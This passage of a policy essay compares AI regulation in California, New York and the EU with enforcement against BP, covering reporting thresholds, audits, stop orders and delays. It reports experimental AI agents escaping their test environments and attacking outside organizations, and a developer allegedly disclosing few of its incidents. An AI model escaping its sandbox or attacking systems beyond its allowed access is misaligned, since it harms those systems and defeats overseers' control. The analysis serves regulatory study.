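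Confidentiality could make it harder for these authorities to put the whole record together. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, California's incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and the state will publish only an anonymized yearly summary. An official in New York who reads the summary may learn that incidents are becoming more common, but not which developer is having them. BP's top refining executives had a similar problem with the combined safety data from their refineries. The good reasons for keeping security details from the public don't apply in the same way to other regulators.

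Splitting oversight among regulators should, in one respect, do less harm with AI than it did in BP's case. BP's regulators oversaw different technologies, and an expert on refinery relief valves could not easily judge an offshore well. AI regulators in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels mostly deal with the same models from the same few companies, so evidence that a developer monitors its experiments badly is useful to all of them if they can share it.

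### Checks that rely on the company's own data

OSHA learned about the repairs at Texas City mainly from a consultant. After one audit, the consultant relied on what BP told it. SB 53 also depends heavily on developers' own accounts. According to the law firm O'Melveny, each large developer writes its own safety framework, assesses the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models, and reports that assessment to the Office of Emergency Services.

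Before the law took effect, the advocacy group ARI wrote in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues are more optimistic. They describe a system that trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because the companies have most of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to verify what the companies say. But they acknowledge that California still needs to get better at evaluating AI models and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

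The two views differ less than they seem to, because ARI describes what the law requires, while Singer and colleagues describe how the state could carry it out. BP's record supports ARI's concern about the period before the checks are working. OSHA had the power to inspect Texas City throughout the 2005 agreement, but did not begin its comprehensive follow-up inspection until four months before the agreement expired.

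New York's final law dropped an earlier draft's requirement for third-party audits, though developers must report incidents within 72 hours (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The European Commission is better placed to examine a model itself instead of relying on reports, because it can demand access and fine a provider that refuses. It will still need people who know what to test, something MMS's inspectors often did not know.

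California's case shows how much a developer can leave out of its public account. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators, according to Xinhua. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, Boone reports.

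Some failures never appear in a company's data. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. BP's leak detection at Prudhoe Bay failed similarly. A fine for failing to report an incident gives a company no reason to improve its detection and could discourage it from looking. Regulators can reduce this problem by testing the company's monitoring system.

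The reporting threshold matters too. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California considered the Hugging Face break-in below SB 53's threshold. The law targets "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A regulator that waited for harm on that scale would have missed most of the warnings in BP's record, including the accidents at Grangemouth and the earlier releases from the Texas City blowdown stack.

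According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in. A lower reporting threshold would bring in more reports of minor events, and the state would need staff to sort through them. The extra work is probably worthwhile for a technology with few past accidents to study.

### Breaches answered with more time

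When BP failed to finish its safety work at Texas City, prosecutors accepted a new agreement instead of going back to the judge. There has been less time for repeated breaches of AI law, but in California a serious incident has already followed a safety agreement. In 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring after the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report, describes the agreement.

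Bonta's response was much tougher than the Justice Department's response to BP. Within four months of the break-in, he asked a court to order changes. Whether this works better will depend on the order. If the court tells OpenAI to improve its safeguards without saying what it must do, by when and who will check, the two sides could read the terms differently, as happened with BP's 2005 agreement.

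SB 53 has been slower to produce results. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the dispute might become the law's first test, according to Fortune (2026). When Bonta sued in November, he relied on two older, general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Federal prosecutors had similarly used the Clean Air Act over the Texas City explosion.

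California law gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law is more flexible about reports on the risks of internal use, which are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer". A developer that can choose its own schedule has less reason to fear missing a deadline.

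New York will fine developers $1,000 a day for failing to file disclosures, according to AI Law Wiki, which comes to $365,000 for a full year's delay. OSHA could fine BP up to $7,000 a day for an uncorrected hazard at Texas City, and BP still left work unfinished.

The EU could also end up negotiating over deadlines. Article 93 allows the Commission to discuss a serious risk with a provider, accept its commitments to reduce the risk, make them binding and close the matter. This makes sense when the company knows best how to fix its model. But such a deal would closely resemble OSHA's 2005 agreement with BP, and would need the features OSHA added in 2010: detailed schedules, outside experts with access, and a rule for what happens until the fixes are finished.

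### Stopping an activity instead of fining it

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, another leading AI developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that such interventions amount to a licensing system, although the president's June order on AI disclaimed any licensing requirement.

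An order like this is more like one of MMS's shut-ins than a fine. It takes effect before a court has determined how much harm a company has done, and the company loses revenue every day until officials are satisfied. It also doesn't depend on managers' estimates of a remote risk. That would have helped at Macondo, where a day's pause to investigate the pressure test could have prevented the blowout.

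But a regulator has to know what to stop. On 20 April 2010, MMS had the power to order a shut-in, but it had no inspector on the rig who could have used that power. Similarly, an order to withdraw released models would not have covered the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them. To prevent that kind of incident, the government would need authority over internal experiments and a way to learn about them in time.

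Stop orders also need clear conditions for lifting them. Under the shutdown rule in OSHA's 2010 agreement with BP, both sides knew in advance what would trigger or avoid a shutdown. Without such conditions, a developer can't tell which safety work will get its models back on sale, and officials can use the power for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Years between the violation and the penalty

California has moved quickly so far. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September, and the state sued less than seven weeks later. After BP's Texas City explosion, OSHA settled its first penalty within six months, but the criminal case took almost four years. The federal civil penalty for BP's Alaska leaks took five years.

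However, a company can fight a lawsuit for years. BP received willful citations in October 2009 and fought them until July 2012. OpenAI has already objected that California is singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and it has the resources for a long case.

The Commission is at an earlier stage. In October 2026 it sent information requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Stanciuc reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

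A dispute over the AI Act's scope could add to the delay. The act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the act covers such failures. If it does not, the 3 percent ceiling will not matter in these cases. BP's offshore penalties had a similar gap, because no rule specified how the crew should carry out the pressure test.

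Delay is likely to do more damage in AI than it did at Texas City. A refinery tower can operate for decades, so a penalty that arrives four years late may still lead to repairs on the same equipment. AI developers replace their models much faster, so a court order about one experimental model could be obsolete before the appeals are over. An order about how a company isolates and monitors its tests would still be useful for later models.

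### Where the comparison is weakest

Looking to other industries for lessons about AI is an established approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed the "trust but verify" principle behind SB 53, used historical analysis along with experiments and modeling. But BP's history shows the risk of applying lessons from one technology to another. Managers learned from Texas City to count leaks, which was useful at a refinery but gave them little information about the danger of drilling a well. A regulator who copied the oil industry's safety measures for AI could make a similar mistake.

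The biggest difference is that oil companies have mature technical standards. An engineer can calculate whether a relief valve is large enough, and OSHA could cite BP for each one that was too small. There is much less agreement about how to show that an AI system is safe. SB 53 responds by holding developers to their own frameworks. This lets the rules change with the technology, but it also rewards vague promises, because a developer that promises "appropriate" testing is harder to fault than one that commits to specific tests and skips them.

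Weak standards also make negligence harder to prove. BP's Alaska subsidiary avoided a finding of negligence over the Lisburne rupture partly because a judge thought it had followed accepted industry practice. OpenAI's argument that every major lab faces the same problem could support a similar defense. If all leading developers test dangerous models in poorly isolated environments, a court that relies on common practice may find that none of them was negligent.

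Regulators also have far better statistics on oil accidents than on AI accidents. They can compare injury rates, count kicks and estimate how often equipment fails. Singer and colleagues describe the shortage of evidence on AI as a dilemma, because acting too early may lock in ineffective rules, while waiting could leave the public exposed. The shortage is a good reason to put more effort now into collecting incident reports than into fine-tuning the size of fines.

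Courts and governments could put figures on most of the harm BP caused, including spilled oil, lost royalties, medical bills and cleanup, even if they argued over the amounts. They could also price some AI incidents, such as a hacked system that needs repair, but not the worst outcomes that AI researchers discuss. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". No company could pay for such an event, and there might be no working court to collect the money. Penalties can help with these risks only by changing what developers do beforehand, so the inspections, access and stop orders matter more for AI than they did for oil.

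AI developers have also paused or delayed some of their own work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay.

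These pauses are better evidence of caution than a safety slogan, because a developer that pauses loses time in a competitive industry. At Macondo, by contrast, most of the risky decisions saved time. But BP also acted voluntarily at Texas City when it began removing its blowdown stacks without waiting for an order, and the harder work on relief valves still took years of outside pressure. A developer that pauses voluntarily also decides when to resume, and outsiders can judge that decision only if they can see what it fixed during the pause.
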